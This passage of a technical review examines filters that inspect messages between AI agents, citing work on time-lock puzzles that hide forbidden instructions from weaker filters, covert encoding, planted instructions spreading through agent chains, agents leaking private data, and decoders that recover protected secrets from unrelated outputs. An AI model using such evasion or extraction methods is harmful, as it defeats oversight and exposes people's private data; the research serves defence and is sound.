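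Glukhov and colleagues then describe a filter that can meet the limit, which they adapt from a technique for protecting people who answer sensitive survey questions. In this *randomised response* mechanism, the filter delivers the real reply with probability t and otherwise sends a safe one, such as an empty message. If L is the most that a single reply could leak on average, the filter sets

t = min(1, ε / L).

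The random choice doesn't depend on the secret, so an empty message reveals nothing about it. This avoids the problem with a filter that knows the patient's PIN and blocks any message containing it.

If a reply about the eight slots can leak 3 bits and the clinic allows 0.3, then t is 0.1 and the orchestrator receives one answer in ten. Glukhov and colleagues prove that usefulness falls by the same factor if the safe replies are useless to the user. Ten filtered replies therefore deliver one useful answer on average and have a leakage bound of 3 bits, the same as a single unfiltered reply. The clinic would do as well by sending fewer messages. The limit also holds only on average, and any reply that gets through is unaltered.

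With free text, the clinic would also have to find L, the worst case over every question and observer the guarantee covers, and it has no obvious way to do that.

Other mechanisms may do better, but Glukhov and colleagues show that any filter meeting the limit restricts what honest users can learn. The restriction matters most when the useful and forbidden information overlap. At the clinic, it affects the diagnosis much more than the PIN because the PIN is irrelevant to scheduling.

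### Filters with less computing power than the model

Filters are usually much smaller than the models they guard, because a large filter adds cost and delay. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to show how this difference in size can make a filter fail. The paper analyses prompt filters, which check what goes into a model, and output filters, which check what comes out. A filter between two agents is an output filter for the sender and a prompt filter for the receiver.

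The main result is about prompt filters and relies on time-lock puzzles. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve. In the version that Ball and colleagues use, the solver must calculate

r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two large prime numbers. The only known way to do this without the primes is to square r repeatedly, t times, and extra processors don't help because each squaring needs the result of the last. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. No one has proved that solvers can't find a shortcut too, so the result depends on an assumption, although cryptographers have decades of experience with it.

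The proof hides a forbidden instruction in such a puzzle. The puzzle looks like random numbers, so it can replace the ones that would normally determine the wording of an innocent prompt. A model with enough computing time can recover the puzzle and solve it. A much faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one, so it must either let the instruction through or block ordinary prompts as well.

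The theorem proves that there are models for which no such filter works. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents it more broadly, as a result about any filter-based protection. The model in the proof has a special routine for finding and solving puzzles. Ball and colleagues accept that this model is contrived, but they point out that attackers have exploited contrived-looking weaknesses before. In 2016, for example, attackers used one in Ethereum smart contracts to steal more than $60 million. The result rules out a guarantee that covers every possible model, but it doesn't show that a given filter fails with a given pair of agents.

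The time-lock argument doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing power as the receiver. Ball and colleagues object that a developer with a trustworthy filter that powerful would have little reason to use the untrusted model. That objection is weaker at the clinic. The filter and the records agent could be copies of the same model, and the filter would still be useful because it hasn't read the patient's file.

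Giving the filter more computing power doesn't help if the agents share a secret key. Ball and colleagues prove that every filter with a realistic running time then fails, assuming only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). They prove a similar result for public-key encryption. But the sender still has to encrypt the message, and *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) proves that a model generating one token at a time with little private memory can't produce fresh public-key ciphertexts without outside help. The clinic therefore has a reason not to give the records agent tools for running code, though hidden working notes might serve as the private memory it otherwise lacks.

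The output-filter result is stronger in one respect, because it holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model, but it assumes that neither can evaluate the harm. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the published version of the paper, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise.

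This result applies less strongly to privacy than to other harms. In the proof, detecting the harm can take far more computation than any filter could perform. But a message discloses the diagnosis to the orchestrator only if the orchestrator can extract it, and the orchestrator has limited computing power too. If the orchestrator has no key or background knowledge that the filter lacks, a filter with equal computing power could in principle extract the same information.

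Filters that rewrite messages have a related limit. Ball and colleagues show that if a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in a model's text) survives a certain class of edits, an attacker can hide instructions that survive the same edits. No current watermark has been proven to survive every edit that preserves meaning, so the theorem does not rule out a filter that removes hidden instructions by paraphrasing thoroughly.

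### Careless senders and short lists of messages

Amer and colleagues give a formula for how much the sender's intentions matter. Let α be the share of messages that come from an adversary, σ the chance that the adversary gets a forbidden message past the filter, and λ the smallest loss this causes. The expected loss per message is at least ασλ, however well the filter handles ordinary traffic. If an attacker controls one message in 100 and succeeds half the time, the attacker causes a loss on one message in 200.

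If the sender is merely careless, α is zero. The sender doesn't encode anything, build puzzles or divide a secret into innocent-looking pieces. None of these theorems sets a minimum error rate for a filter here, so the filter's reliability has to be measured.

Restricting messages to a short list removes other assumptions. A filter can check exactly whether a message is one of the eight slots. The cryptographic proofs require an innocent source with very many possible messages, because the choice of message has to encode a puzzle, and a choice among eight slots can encode only 3 bits. In an appendix, Glukhov and colleagues recommend a fixed list of message templates, with any variable details stored where the receiving model doesn't read them. A developer can check every template in advance. The receiver can still assign a hidden meaning to each template, as in Glukhov and colleagues' two-message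 example, so the clinic must also limit the number of messages.

Even a perfect check of the list can't show whether the agent used the diagnosis to choose its slot. An agent that always picks the earliest free slot and one that reserves slot 1 for diabetic patients may both send "slot 1" for the same patient. A filter that reads only the message must treat both cases the same way, so it either blocks an honest answer or lets a disclosure through. The problem arises without cryptography or colluding agents, and a more intelligent filter would face the same choice.

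## Experiments with filters between cooperating agents

In the main experiments on careless senders, several agents cooperate on an office task, a filter inspects their messages to each other, and a detector counts the private information that gets through. The detector counts only what it recognises, so it would miss a diagnosis that affected only the choice of slot.

### Leaks that an output filter never receives

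For the *AgentLeak* benchmark, El Yagoubi and colleagues ran 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work on five models, which gave 4,979 usable records. Each multi-agent system consisted of a coordinator and a worker. Two specialists had judged which private fields each task required, and any other private field that appeared in a channel counted as a leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues don't claim that every such leak is a breach. A scheduling agent that receives a full medical history may do no harm with it, but the transfer breaks the rule that an agent should get only what it needs, and it gives an attacker one more place to find the data.

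Messages between the agents leaked about two and a half times as often as final outputs. In 41.7% of runs (62.4% in healthcare), the final output was clean but a message or the shared memory held private data. Anyone auditing only final outputs would have approved those runs.

| Model | Final output leaked | Inter-agent message leaked | Clean output, internal leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
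| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |

All five models came out in 2024 and are several generations behind the best models of late 2026, so their leak rates are a poor guide to how much a current model would overshare. Newer models may still leak more to fellow agents than to users, since all five did, including the one that leaked least.

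In the main experiment, attackers made little difference to how often messages leaked. Leaks occurred in 69.3% of runs without an attacker, in 70.6% of runs where someone had planted hostile content in outside material such as web pages, and in 66.3% of runs with a compromised tool or agent. A smaller test of four popular agent frameworks, the software that connects the agents, found much lower rates of 28% to 35% in scenarios without attackers. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks in the main experiment. But messages in that experiment leaked about as often without an attacker, so something else in the set-up must explain the difference.

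They then compared defences on a set of demanding scenarios without attackers. With no defence, final outputs leaked in 48% of cases and internal channels in 31%. Telling the agents to respect privacy cut leaks in final outputs to 19% but reduced internal leaks by only 6%. An output sanitizer cut leaks in final outputs to 1% but had no effect on the internal channels, because it never received the agents' messages.

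### The same filter on internal channels

El Yagoubi and colleagues also built a filter that applied this kind of redaction to inter-agent messages and shared memory. They tested it on 120 scenarios, 30 from each field, using two frameworks. Internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly in scenarios where the agents legitimately needed to share data. With so few scenarios, the true drop in task success could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 8.2 percentage points.

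This filter had a considerable advantage because it didn't have to work out what was sensitive. It masked fields using each scenario's own list of what was private and what each channel could carry. The clinic could do something similar by giving its filter the patient's file, but a hostile sender could then use the filter's decisions to find the PIN.

In a later paper, Ogundoyin and Ikram write that blanket redaction in *AgentLeak* lowered task success by 30 to 65 points, though elsewhere in the paper they put the drop at 4.7 points. The larger figure looks like a misreading of a separate analysis of 50 scenarios, in which El Yagoubi and colleagues report that task success fell *to* between 35% and 65% under strict settings. If those scenarios also started from 78.6%, the drop was between about 14 and 44 points.

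That is still much more than 4.7 points, because the settings withheld different data. The filter in the 120-scenario test let through the fields on the permitted list. The strict settings stopped agents from sharing any sensitive data, including data the task needed. In the clinic example, a filter that treated the patient's availability as private would make scheduling impossible.

The filter also left other routes for leaks open. In a further test of 100 scenarios per model, agents put private data into requests to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model, and into their logs even more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the cleanest final outputs, put private data into 74% of tool requests and 85% of logs.

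### Checking who will receive a message

In a two-agent system, a message has few chances to travel further than it should. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran 485 of the *AgentLeak* scenarios in six arrangements each: a coordinator with one worker or with six; groups of four, seven or ten agents that can all message each other; and a seven-agent hierarchy. They treated every agent added in the larger arrangements as having no right to the private data.

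The share of scenarios with a leak somewhere stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%. But in the larger arrangements, private data reached at least one added agent in 34% to 52% of scenarios. This can happen even when the first disclosure is proper. For example, the clinic's records agent might tell a billing agent about a treatment, and the billing agent might then pass that information to an agent that only sends reminders.

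Those figures are for Qwen3-32B. Private data reached the added agents in 57% to 66% of scenarios with GPT-5-mini, but in 9% to 12% with Gemini-3.7-Flash. Gemini rarely forwarded structured details such as Social Security numbers and salaries. It forwarded information written as a description much more often, including a criminal history in 63.6% of cases in the hierarchy.

The framework mattered even more. With the model held constant, leakage ranged from 0.3% in Google's Agent Development Kit to 43.4% in AutoGen. This may be partly because frameworks pass information along differently. In AutoGen's version of the hierarchy, private data reached an added agent in 34.0% of runs when that agent was one step away, but in only 2.8% when other agents had to relay it. LangGraph, which keeps a shared record that later agents can use, showed no such drop. AutoGen's agents seem to omit details when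 they relay information, which limits leaks without any filter but presumably removes useful details too.

Agents disclosed the private value in 25.9% of turns where another agent asked them to confirm or deny a particular value, compared with at most 2.7% of turns of any other kind. A careless sender can therefore leak much more if the receiver asks leading questions, even if neither means harm.

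Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter called RECONS that follows their three steps of detecting, deciding and transforming:

1. **Detect.** The filter combines pattern matching, two programs that label names and similar items and, for free text, a language-model judge.
2. **Decide.** The filter checks whether this receiver may have this value. On channels with no identifiable receiver, it uses a general list of permitted fields.
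3. **Transform.** If the receiver may not have the value, the filter chooses a method to suit it: encryption for an account number, a pseudonym for a name, and rewording by a language model for a sensitive description. If three rewordings fail a check, it deletes the passage.

The model had difficulty rewording private information without disclosing it. When it changed "pending harassment lawsuit" to "pending legal matter", the judge still counted this as a disclosure. Some rewordings repeated the private value, and the judge missed this until Ogundoyin and Ikram added a search for exact copies.

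The researchers developed RECONS on 80 scenarios and tested it on the other 405, where private values appeared 34,884 times across the six arrangements. For comparison, they tested Presidio, an open-source redaction tool, and a filter that redacted every private value it detected. They also tested a version of RECONS that used only the general list of permitted fields and ignored the receiver.

| Filter | Unauthorised disclosures remaining | Authorised disclosures kept |
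|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 0% |
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS, ignoring the receiver | 29.81% | 100% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

RECONS stopped nearly as many unauthorised disclosures as blanket redaction and kept far more of the authorised ones. The evidence for the second result is limited, because the test included only 303 authorised disclosures, from 10 scenarios. The 0% for having no filter is also odd. An unfiltered message should deliver everything to its rightful receiver, so the measure may not quite match its definition.

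The version that ignored the receiver kept every authorised disclosure and let through only about half a percentage point more of the unauthorised ones. In this test, the advantage over blanket redaction came from the list of permitted fields, and checking the receiver added little. Checking the receiver could matter more in a system where many values may go to one agent but not another, which is the case RECONS is meant for.

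Ogundoyin and Ikram also tried a stricter rule than deciding by the immediate receiver alone. It withheld a value if the receiver could pass it to an unauthorised agent, whether or not the receiver ever did. The rule blocked 14 of 17 authorised disclosures in the development scenarios, so they left it out.

The main weakness was detection. Of the unauthorised disclosures that remained after RECONS, 95.5% were values that the filter had failed to detect. Most of the rest were on channels with no identifiable receiver. Information that is sensitive because of its meaning, such as a diagnosis or a legal strategy, got through 55.7% of the time, compared with 17.6% for names and addresses. Better patterns can fix some gaps quickly, but they don't help with a diagnosis, which has no fixed format. An early version of the filter found only 19.6% of local phone numbers, and adding a pattern for their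 format raised this to 99.3%.

Detection probably also explains much of the difference from the 2.4% in *AgentLeak*. Ogundoyin and Ikram modelled their blanket redaction on *AgentLeak*'s filter, but their version had to find the private values itself and left 28.3% in place. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because their study counts each appearance of a private value.

The detector still found a disclosure in only seven cases after RECONS had altered a value. This result is partly circular, because RECONS used the same detector to approve its rewordings. Ogundoyin and Ikram did not measure how many tasks the agents completed, so the effect of RECONS on the agents' work is unknown.

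### Harmless answers that combine

RECONS checks each value separately, so it can miss permitted facts that together disclose a secret. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* tests this problem with 119 scenarios. Each agent holds a table of harmless facts, and a questioner can find the target only by combining answers from several agents. In one scenario, the questioner combines flight lists, payment methods, staff details and approvals to identify an employee who flew to Honolulu at the company's expense. Some targets are sensitive and others are harmless, so a good defence has to distinguish them.

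The questioner was an agent running Qwen3-32B, and the researchers gave it a correct plan for each scenario. This made the test close to a worst case, because the questioner never failed for lack of a plan. Under each of several defences, the agents holding the tables decided for themselves whether to answer, with no separate filter. The table gives the percentage of sensitive targets that the questioner failed to find, then the percentage of harmless targets it found.

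| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Also know the sensitive combinations and past questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Also estimate what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Pool histories, and let any agent veto an answer | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

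With step-by-step reasoning alone, Qwen and Gemini gave no sign of distinguishing sensitive targets from harmless ones. When Qwen was answering, the questioner missed 31.1% of each kind. The two failure rates also matched when Gemini was answering. These "blocked" cases were probably ordinary failures of a questioner working through several steps.

Telling Qwen and Gemini which combinations were sensitive and what the questioner had already asked barely helped them, but the same information raised GPT-5's rate from 70.5% to 92.1%. A capable model given this information could therefore recognise many of the dangerous combinations, so the results for the two weaker models may not apply to newer ones.

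Qwen and Gemini needed an explicit instruction to consider the questioner's aims, and then refused too many harmless requests. Pooling the histories, which resembles a filter that keeps a record of all the traffic about a patient, gave a better balance. But no defence both blocked the sensitive target and allowed the matching harmless one in more than 61.8% of paired scenarios.

Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for the same kind of leak and found none. They tested whether a reader could recover a secret from content that did not disclose it, using one channel (2,954 cases), two channels together (3,195 pairs) or the combined content two agents had seen (172,949 pairs). A judge reported 550 recoveries among the 179,098 cases, but Ogundoyin and Ikram checked each one by hand and rejected them all. Usually the judge had picked out a wrong value or had no evidence for the right one, and in 60 cases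 one of the two agents had already seen the secret in full.

The two findings are compatible because the experiments distributed the secret differently. In the 119 scenarios, the researchers split each secret into pieces that together were enough to work it out, and a questioner with a plan tried to collect them. In the *AgentLeak* scenarios, one agent received the whole secret at the start, and the others saw whatever reached them during the work. A Social Security number normally can't be worked out from the other details in a file, even if agents pool them. The first experiment measures how well agents resist a determined questioner when the pieces are available, while the second tests for accidental reconstruction in ordinary work.

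The zero result also has limits. Ogundoyin and Ikram checked only the recoveries that the judge reported, so they would not have found any that it missed. The 179,098 cases came from the same 485 scenarios, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. The researchers looked only for the secret itself, so a clue that merely made diabetes more likely would not have counted. They also tested whether the secret affected the agents' behaviour, but the way they had generated the data left that result unclear.

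At the clinic, the diagnosis is easier to reconstruct by accident than the PIN, because a patient's medicines, clinic and free days may together identify an illness. It matters less whether anyone means to collect those facts when the orchestrator has to receive all of them to do its work.

### False and hostile content

A filter between agents can also be intended to stop false or hostile content from spreading. To study this, Wang (2026) built a chain of four agents in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*: a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator. Each ran on GPT-4o-mini with its own context. Wang planted unwanted content, such as a false fact or an instruction, only in the planner's context. A language-model judge then decided whether each agent had adopted the content in its output.

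Without any checks, the planner's output adopted the planted content in 40 of 100 runs, the executor's in 47, the specialist's in 72 and the validator's in 75. The validator was presumably meant to catch mistakes. In at least 35 runs, the judge found the content in the validator's output but not in the planner's, so a filter using the same judge would have passed the planner's message. The content may not always have spread through that message, because the agents could also affect each other through tool results and a shared tool registry.

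When Wang added a check at every handover, the share of contaminated final outputs fell from 75% to 0%. Another method, which looked for unusual behaviour and adjusted its own thresholds, reduced it to 4%. Even with the checks, at least one agent still adopted the planted content in 60% of runs.

The check that reached 0% compared each output with a reference that Wang had generated before planting anything. A real system would seldom have such a reference. The clinic would need a trustworthy copy of the records agent's answer, and if it had one, it would have little need for the agent. Wang therefore treats the result as an upper bound.

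A more realistic check uses a second call to a model, with a clean context and no reference answer. Wang tried this on single agents running eight models, with 20 runs for each model and condition. The check reduced contamination by 20% to 79%, with a median of 36.5%. External validation did better, leaving contamination at 10% or less for seven of the eight models.

Asking a model to check its own answer in the original context was unreliable. Contamination stayed at 75% for GPT-4o-mini, fell from 100% to 55% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and rose from 70% to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4, although that rise was only two runs out of 20. A separate filter therefore has an advantage over the sender's own review, because it hasn't read the material that misled the sender.

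Simple rules can help too. On GPT-4o-mini, a filter that removed suspicious patterns from the output cut contamination from 75% to 25%. A rule giving the developer's instructions priority over text from tools did equally well. But pattern matching can also flag answers that correct an error. One of Wang's false claims was that the capital of France is Lyon, and a keyword detector flagged answers saying that the capital was Paris and not Lyon. It wrongly flagged 83% of the answers that corrected a false fact.

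A filter that is a language model may also be vulnerable to what it reads. Wang gave GPT-4o-mini the same kinds of planted content in three types of task. The model adopted the content in 36.7% of runs when looking up information, 27.8% when recommending code, and 98.9% when inspecting code or settings for security flaws. Wang suggests that security work involves following detailed instructions closely, which could make a model more receptive to planted ones. A filter does similar inspection work, although Wang didn't test the filters this way.

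Clean-context checking worked best on false claims, which the checking model could compare with its own knowledge. It was weaker on planted preferences, such as always recommending Python, because a preference isn't true or false. In a further test, all three models tested still followed a planted preference 20 turns later.

The patient's file might also contain a hostile instruction for the records agent to favour slot 8, and the message reaching the filter would then contain only an ordinary slot number. Some designs avoid relying on such a filter by keeping untrusted content away from the agent that makes the plan.

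## Experiments that recover secrets from unrelated outputs

The filters in the office experiments could catch only private information that a message stated or implied. Two studies from 2026 tested whether an observer can recover private information from subtler traces, such as the sender's choice of numbers or the length of its reply. In both, the observer recovered whole numbers from replies that never stated them, but had advantages that the clinic's orchestrator would probably lack.

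### A guessing game with eight models

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze and colleagues set up their experiment as a game. A model receives a secret and an instruction to protect it. An observer sends the model ordinary requests, reads the replies and guesses the secret.

The observer prepares by putting secrets of its own into the same public model and collecting the replies. Because it chose these secrets, it can learn how the replies change from one secret to the next. Suppose it then receives replies r₁, …, rₖ to requests p₁, …, pₖ from the model that holds the real secret. Its best guess is the value s that maximises

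P(r₁ | p₁, s) × … × P(rₖ | pₖ, s).

The observer can't calculate these probabilities exactly for a proprietary model, so Fairoze and colleagues trained smaller language models, called decoders, to estimate the secret from examples.

The experiments, run in April 2026, tested eight models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with random secrets of one, two, four or eight digits. All eight models refused every direct request for the secret, but the decoders recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, they recovered 82% of secrets from Opus and 44% from Gemini. With eight digits, the best decoder got 41% of Gemini's digits right, compared with 10% for guessing. Decoders trained on shuffled secrets did barely better than chance, so the outputs did carry information about the secrets.

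GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked much less. Fairoze and colleagues report that neither model exceeded chance on secrets of four or more digits, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that a decoder correctly guessed the first digit of Grok's eight-digit secrets more than 30% of the time.

These results are best cases, because the researchers chose the most revealing request and the best decoder for each model and secret length. For two-digit secrets, the decoder had also seen every test value in training. This makes the task easier, but it is realistic, since an observer can try all 100 values in advance. The 82% figure depended on follow-up requests that used the digits guessed so far, and it fell to 44% with fixed requests. Training the decoders for those follow-ups took 200,000 queries, costing about $5,000, while about $54 of queries was enough for two-digit secrets.

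The models leaked the most when asked for lists or grids of random numbers, which a scheduling agent seldom has a reason to produce. When asked for creative writing, recipes, quizzes or casual conversation, none of the models leaked detectable information about a two-digit secret.

### Everyday requests and user memories

Ordinary text leaked a one-digit secret in one test. Fairoze and colleagues gave six models 178 requests that real users had sent to a chatbot, then deleted every digit from the replies. The best decoder for each model used the length, style and meaning of the remaining text to guess the secret. It guessed correctly 79% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 61% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 26% for GPT-5.4 nano, compared with 10% by chance. A filter that removed all numbers would have let these replies through.

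The test had only 80 cases per model, and the result may not extend to a PIN. A model that avoids a single digit has to work around it in dates, prices and numbered lists, whereas a particular four-digit number rarely comes up.

Another test used the kind of facts about a user's life that assistants store as memories, such as a health condition or a court case. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a random selection from 15 facts about one user and asked it to do routine writing tasks. A decoder then had to tell from the text whether a given fact had been in Claude's context. The decoder's advantage, the rate at which it correctly reported a fact as present minus the rate at which it wrongly did so, was 0.319. A language-model judge that looked for the fact in the text had an advantage of 0.058.

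The judge reported facts much less readily, which explains some of the gap. It detected 8.2% of the facts that were present and wrongly reported 2.4% of those that were absent. At the same false-alarm rate, the decoder detected 14.0%. Some of the facts the decoder detected were stated openly in the text, such as four days of leave for a court appearance. But from the same email, it also correctly inferred that the context mentioned two books about adoption, which the email never discussed.

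The decoder had trained on the same 15 facts about the same person. An orchestrator that knew nothing about the patient would have no such list of candidates.

Fairoze and colleagues also showed that an attacker who injects text into an agent's input can make the agent pass on a full Social Security number in disguised form. However, this attacker creates a signal rather than finding one already there.

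### What a missing number reveals

Fairoze and colleagues propose that much of the leakage comes from models avoiding the secret. A model that tries to protect a number writes it less often than it otherwise would, and an observer can detect the difference.

Suppose a model lists 300 random numbers between 00 and 99 and never writes the secret one. Each of the other 99 numbers will be missing by chance with probability

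(98/99)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048,

so about five of them will be missing too. The observer is left with roughly six candidates out of 100. After 600 numbers, the expected number of accidental gaps falls to 0.2, and the secret is usually the only number missing.

A filter that searches the list for the secret finds nothing, because the secret's absence from the list reveals it. A filter that deleted the secret wherever it appeared would create the same absence.

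Real models don't choose numbers evenly. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, measured the probabilities that open-weight models give to each number when asked for a random one. Models trained to follow instructions almost never chose the ends of the range and rarely chose multiples of ten, so a missing 50 is weak evidence that 50 is the secret. But *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that instruction-trained models repeat numbers less often than chance would. Fewer numbers are then missing by accident, so a missing number is stronger evidence. The observer has to know these tendencies to interpret the list, and can learn them from its practice queries.

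The secret must affect how often the model writes other numbers, perhaps those that begin with the same digit, because avoiding the secret alone can't explain all the results. With four-digit secrets, the model would have to write about 76,000 numbers before only five others were missing by chance. With eight-digit secrets, a single missing number would be practically undetectable, yet a decoder recovered the first digit every time from Gemini 3.1 Pro's output.

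The evidence for avoidance comes partly from comparing models. Fairoze and colleagues measured it as

1 − (how often the model writes the secret ÷ how often it would by chance),

which is 1 if the model never writes the secret and 0 if it writes it at the chance rate. The models that avoided the secret more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight.

Most of that correlation reflects the difference between models that leak and models that barely do. Among the three leaky models examined separately, it fell to 0.50, and three models are too few for that to be evidence of a relationship. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided the secret less than GPT-5.4 did (0.63 against 0.69) but leaked more.

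Another test placed several numbers in the context and told the model to protect one. The decoders recovered only the protected number more often than chance, which suggests that the leak depends on the instruction and not just on the number's presence. The table shows how often they recovered a two-digit secret exactly, compared with a 1% chance of guessing it.

| Model | Labelled as secret, few other numbers | Labelled as secret, more clutter | In a memory file, few other numbers | In a memory file, more clutter |
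|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.9% | 54.2% | 61.8% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.8% | 44.6% | 31.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 34.7% | 23.3% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.8% | 29.0% | 13.9% | 0.3% |

These figures are lower than the headline results partly because the decoders had not seen the test secrets in training. The last column is closest to the clinic, where the PIN is one line in a long file. In that condition, the leak almost disappeared for three of the four models. With four-digit secrets and far more training data, a decoder recovered 0.3% of secrets from Opus and 1.2% from Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same condition. Both are many times the 0.01% expected by chance, but an observer would still guess wrong nearly always.

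Stronger instructions could make the leak worse. For Claude Opus 4.6, a decoder got 5% of digits right when the model had a one-line instruction to keep the secret private, and 64% when it had a long formal policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording. The researchers trained each decoder under one wording and tested it under five, so a mismatch between training and test wordings may account for some of the low scores.

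Experiments with words also suggest that models avoid forbidden concepts. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that Llama-3.1-8B mentioned a concept in 10% of texts when the prompt left it out, and in none when the prompt forbade it. The texts written under the ban were still slightly closer in meaning to the concept than those written without it being mentioned in the prompt. For example, a model told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care.

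Mann et al. and *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found that banning a word can also make it more likely to appear. An observer who knows this can use it to help recover the secret.

Fairoze and colleagues suggest training models to write a protected number as often as any other. That might work for a PIN, which has a known set of possible values. They don't know how to do it for secrets in ordinary language, because nobody can list all the alternatives that the model would have to write equally often.

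### Testing every PIN with the model's weights

In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They told the model not to reveal the PIN and asked it for ten random even numbers below 10,000. Their observer had the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model calculates its output, so they didn't need to train a decoder.

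Anyone with the weights can recompute the probability of each token under a different prompt. Let c(s) be the prompt with a candidate PIN s inserted, and let y be a list that the model actually wrote, with tokens y₁, …, y_T. The candidate's score is

ℓ(y; s) = (1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | c(s), y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The observer adds up each candidate PIN's scores over all the lists and picks the PIN with the highest total. The right PIN tends to make each list only slightly more probable than a wrong one does, but these differences add up over many lists.

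From one list, the method identified which of four PINs was in the prompt, or that none was, in 77.2% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. To test recovery among all 10,000 PINs, the researchers used a filter that discarded every list containing the PIN, the same digits in another order, or a number that differed from the PIN in one digit. Using about 20 of the remaining lists for each PIN, they recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly and placed 42 among their ten best guesses. In four of the other eight cases, their search took a shortcut and never checked the right PIN against all the lists.

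Fano's inequality relates success at guessing to the information available. Applied to those results, it implies that the 20 lists together carried at least about 8 of the PIN's 13.3 bits. Lists of that form could in principle carry about 2,450 bits, so a tiny fraction of the maximum was enough to identify many of the PINs.

Qwen3-8B seems to have written the PIN more often than chance, so avoidance may not be the main cause here. Before filtering, about 2% of the lists contained the exact PIN, while a list of ten random even numbers would contain a given even PIN only 0.2% of the time and an odd one never. Some PINs in that test, such as 1234, may be numbers the model often writes anyway, though. After the filter removed the copies of the PIN, single-list accuracy stayed above 73%.

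The scoring depends heavily on using the right model. Accuracy was much lower when the researchers used Phi-3.5-Mini or OLMo-2-7B to score Qwen's lists. Those two models also leaked information in their own lists, but a small test recovered only one of six PINs from Phi and none from OLMo.

The leak also depends on variety in the output. When asked for numbers from 1 to 10, the model wrote nearly the same list whatever the PIN was, and accuracy fell to chance. The clinic's eight-slot format similarly leaves little room for choice.

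Stricter instructions reduced the leak without removing it. Accuracy among the five options fell from 79.2% to 60.0% when the prompt told the model not to let the PIN affect its numbers, to 50.4% when it said to act as if there were no PIN, and to 44.0% when it warned that someone would check for leaks. The opposite happened with Claude Opus 4.6, but the instructions differed as well as the models. The formal policy given to Opus emphasised protecting the secret, while two of the instructions given to Qwen told it to ignore the secret.

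Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the scores from which the model picks its number tokens. Recovery fell from four of six PINs to one with moderate noise and none with stronger noise. But the runs without noise also used more precise weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. This defence also has to act while the model is writing, so a filter that receives the finished message can't apply it.

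No model learns anything from the lists in this method, unlike in subliminal learning, where a model acquires a trait by training on another model's number lists. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that subliminal learning is fragile.

### A behavioural test on agents at work

Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for hidden traces of private values in the multi-agent scenarios they used to test RECONS. They ran each scenario twice, changing only the private value, and kept 244 pairs in which their judge found no disclosure in either run. They described each run by 33 features of its structure, such as the number of tool calls at a particular kind of turn. They then tested whether a classifier could use these features to identify which run of the pair it was given.

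Random guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored 50.2% on runs of one turn, 56.6% at five turns and 50.0% at 20. The five-turn score was well above what shuffled labels produced, but Ogundoyin and Ikram traced it to how they had built the data. They had always generated the same member of the pair first, so they couldn't separate an effect of the private value from an effect of the order. Several of the strongest features also consistently favoured one member, which a real trace of the value shouldn't do, because the values were assigned to the members arbitrarily.

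For the same reason, a score of 50% would not show that the value had no effect. The labels "first" and "second" had no consistent relation to the value across scenarios, so a private value could have affected every run without giving the classifier a general rule to learn. The decoders in the number experiments had a much easier task, because they saw many replies for known secrets and could learn the effect of each one.

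Ogundoyin and Ikram also ran the model at temperature 0, which makes it pick the most probable token each time, so a small shift in probabilities often leaves the text unchanged. Fairoze and colleagues and Bhardwaj and colleagues used temperature 1, where such shifts show up over many samples.

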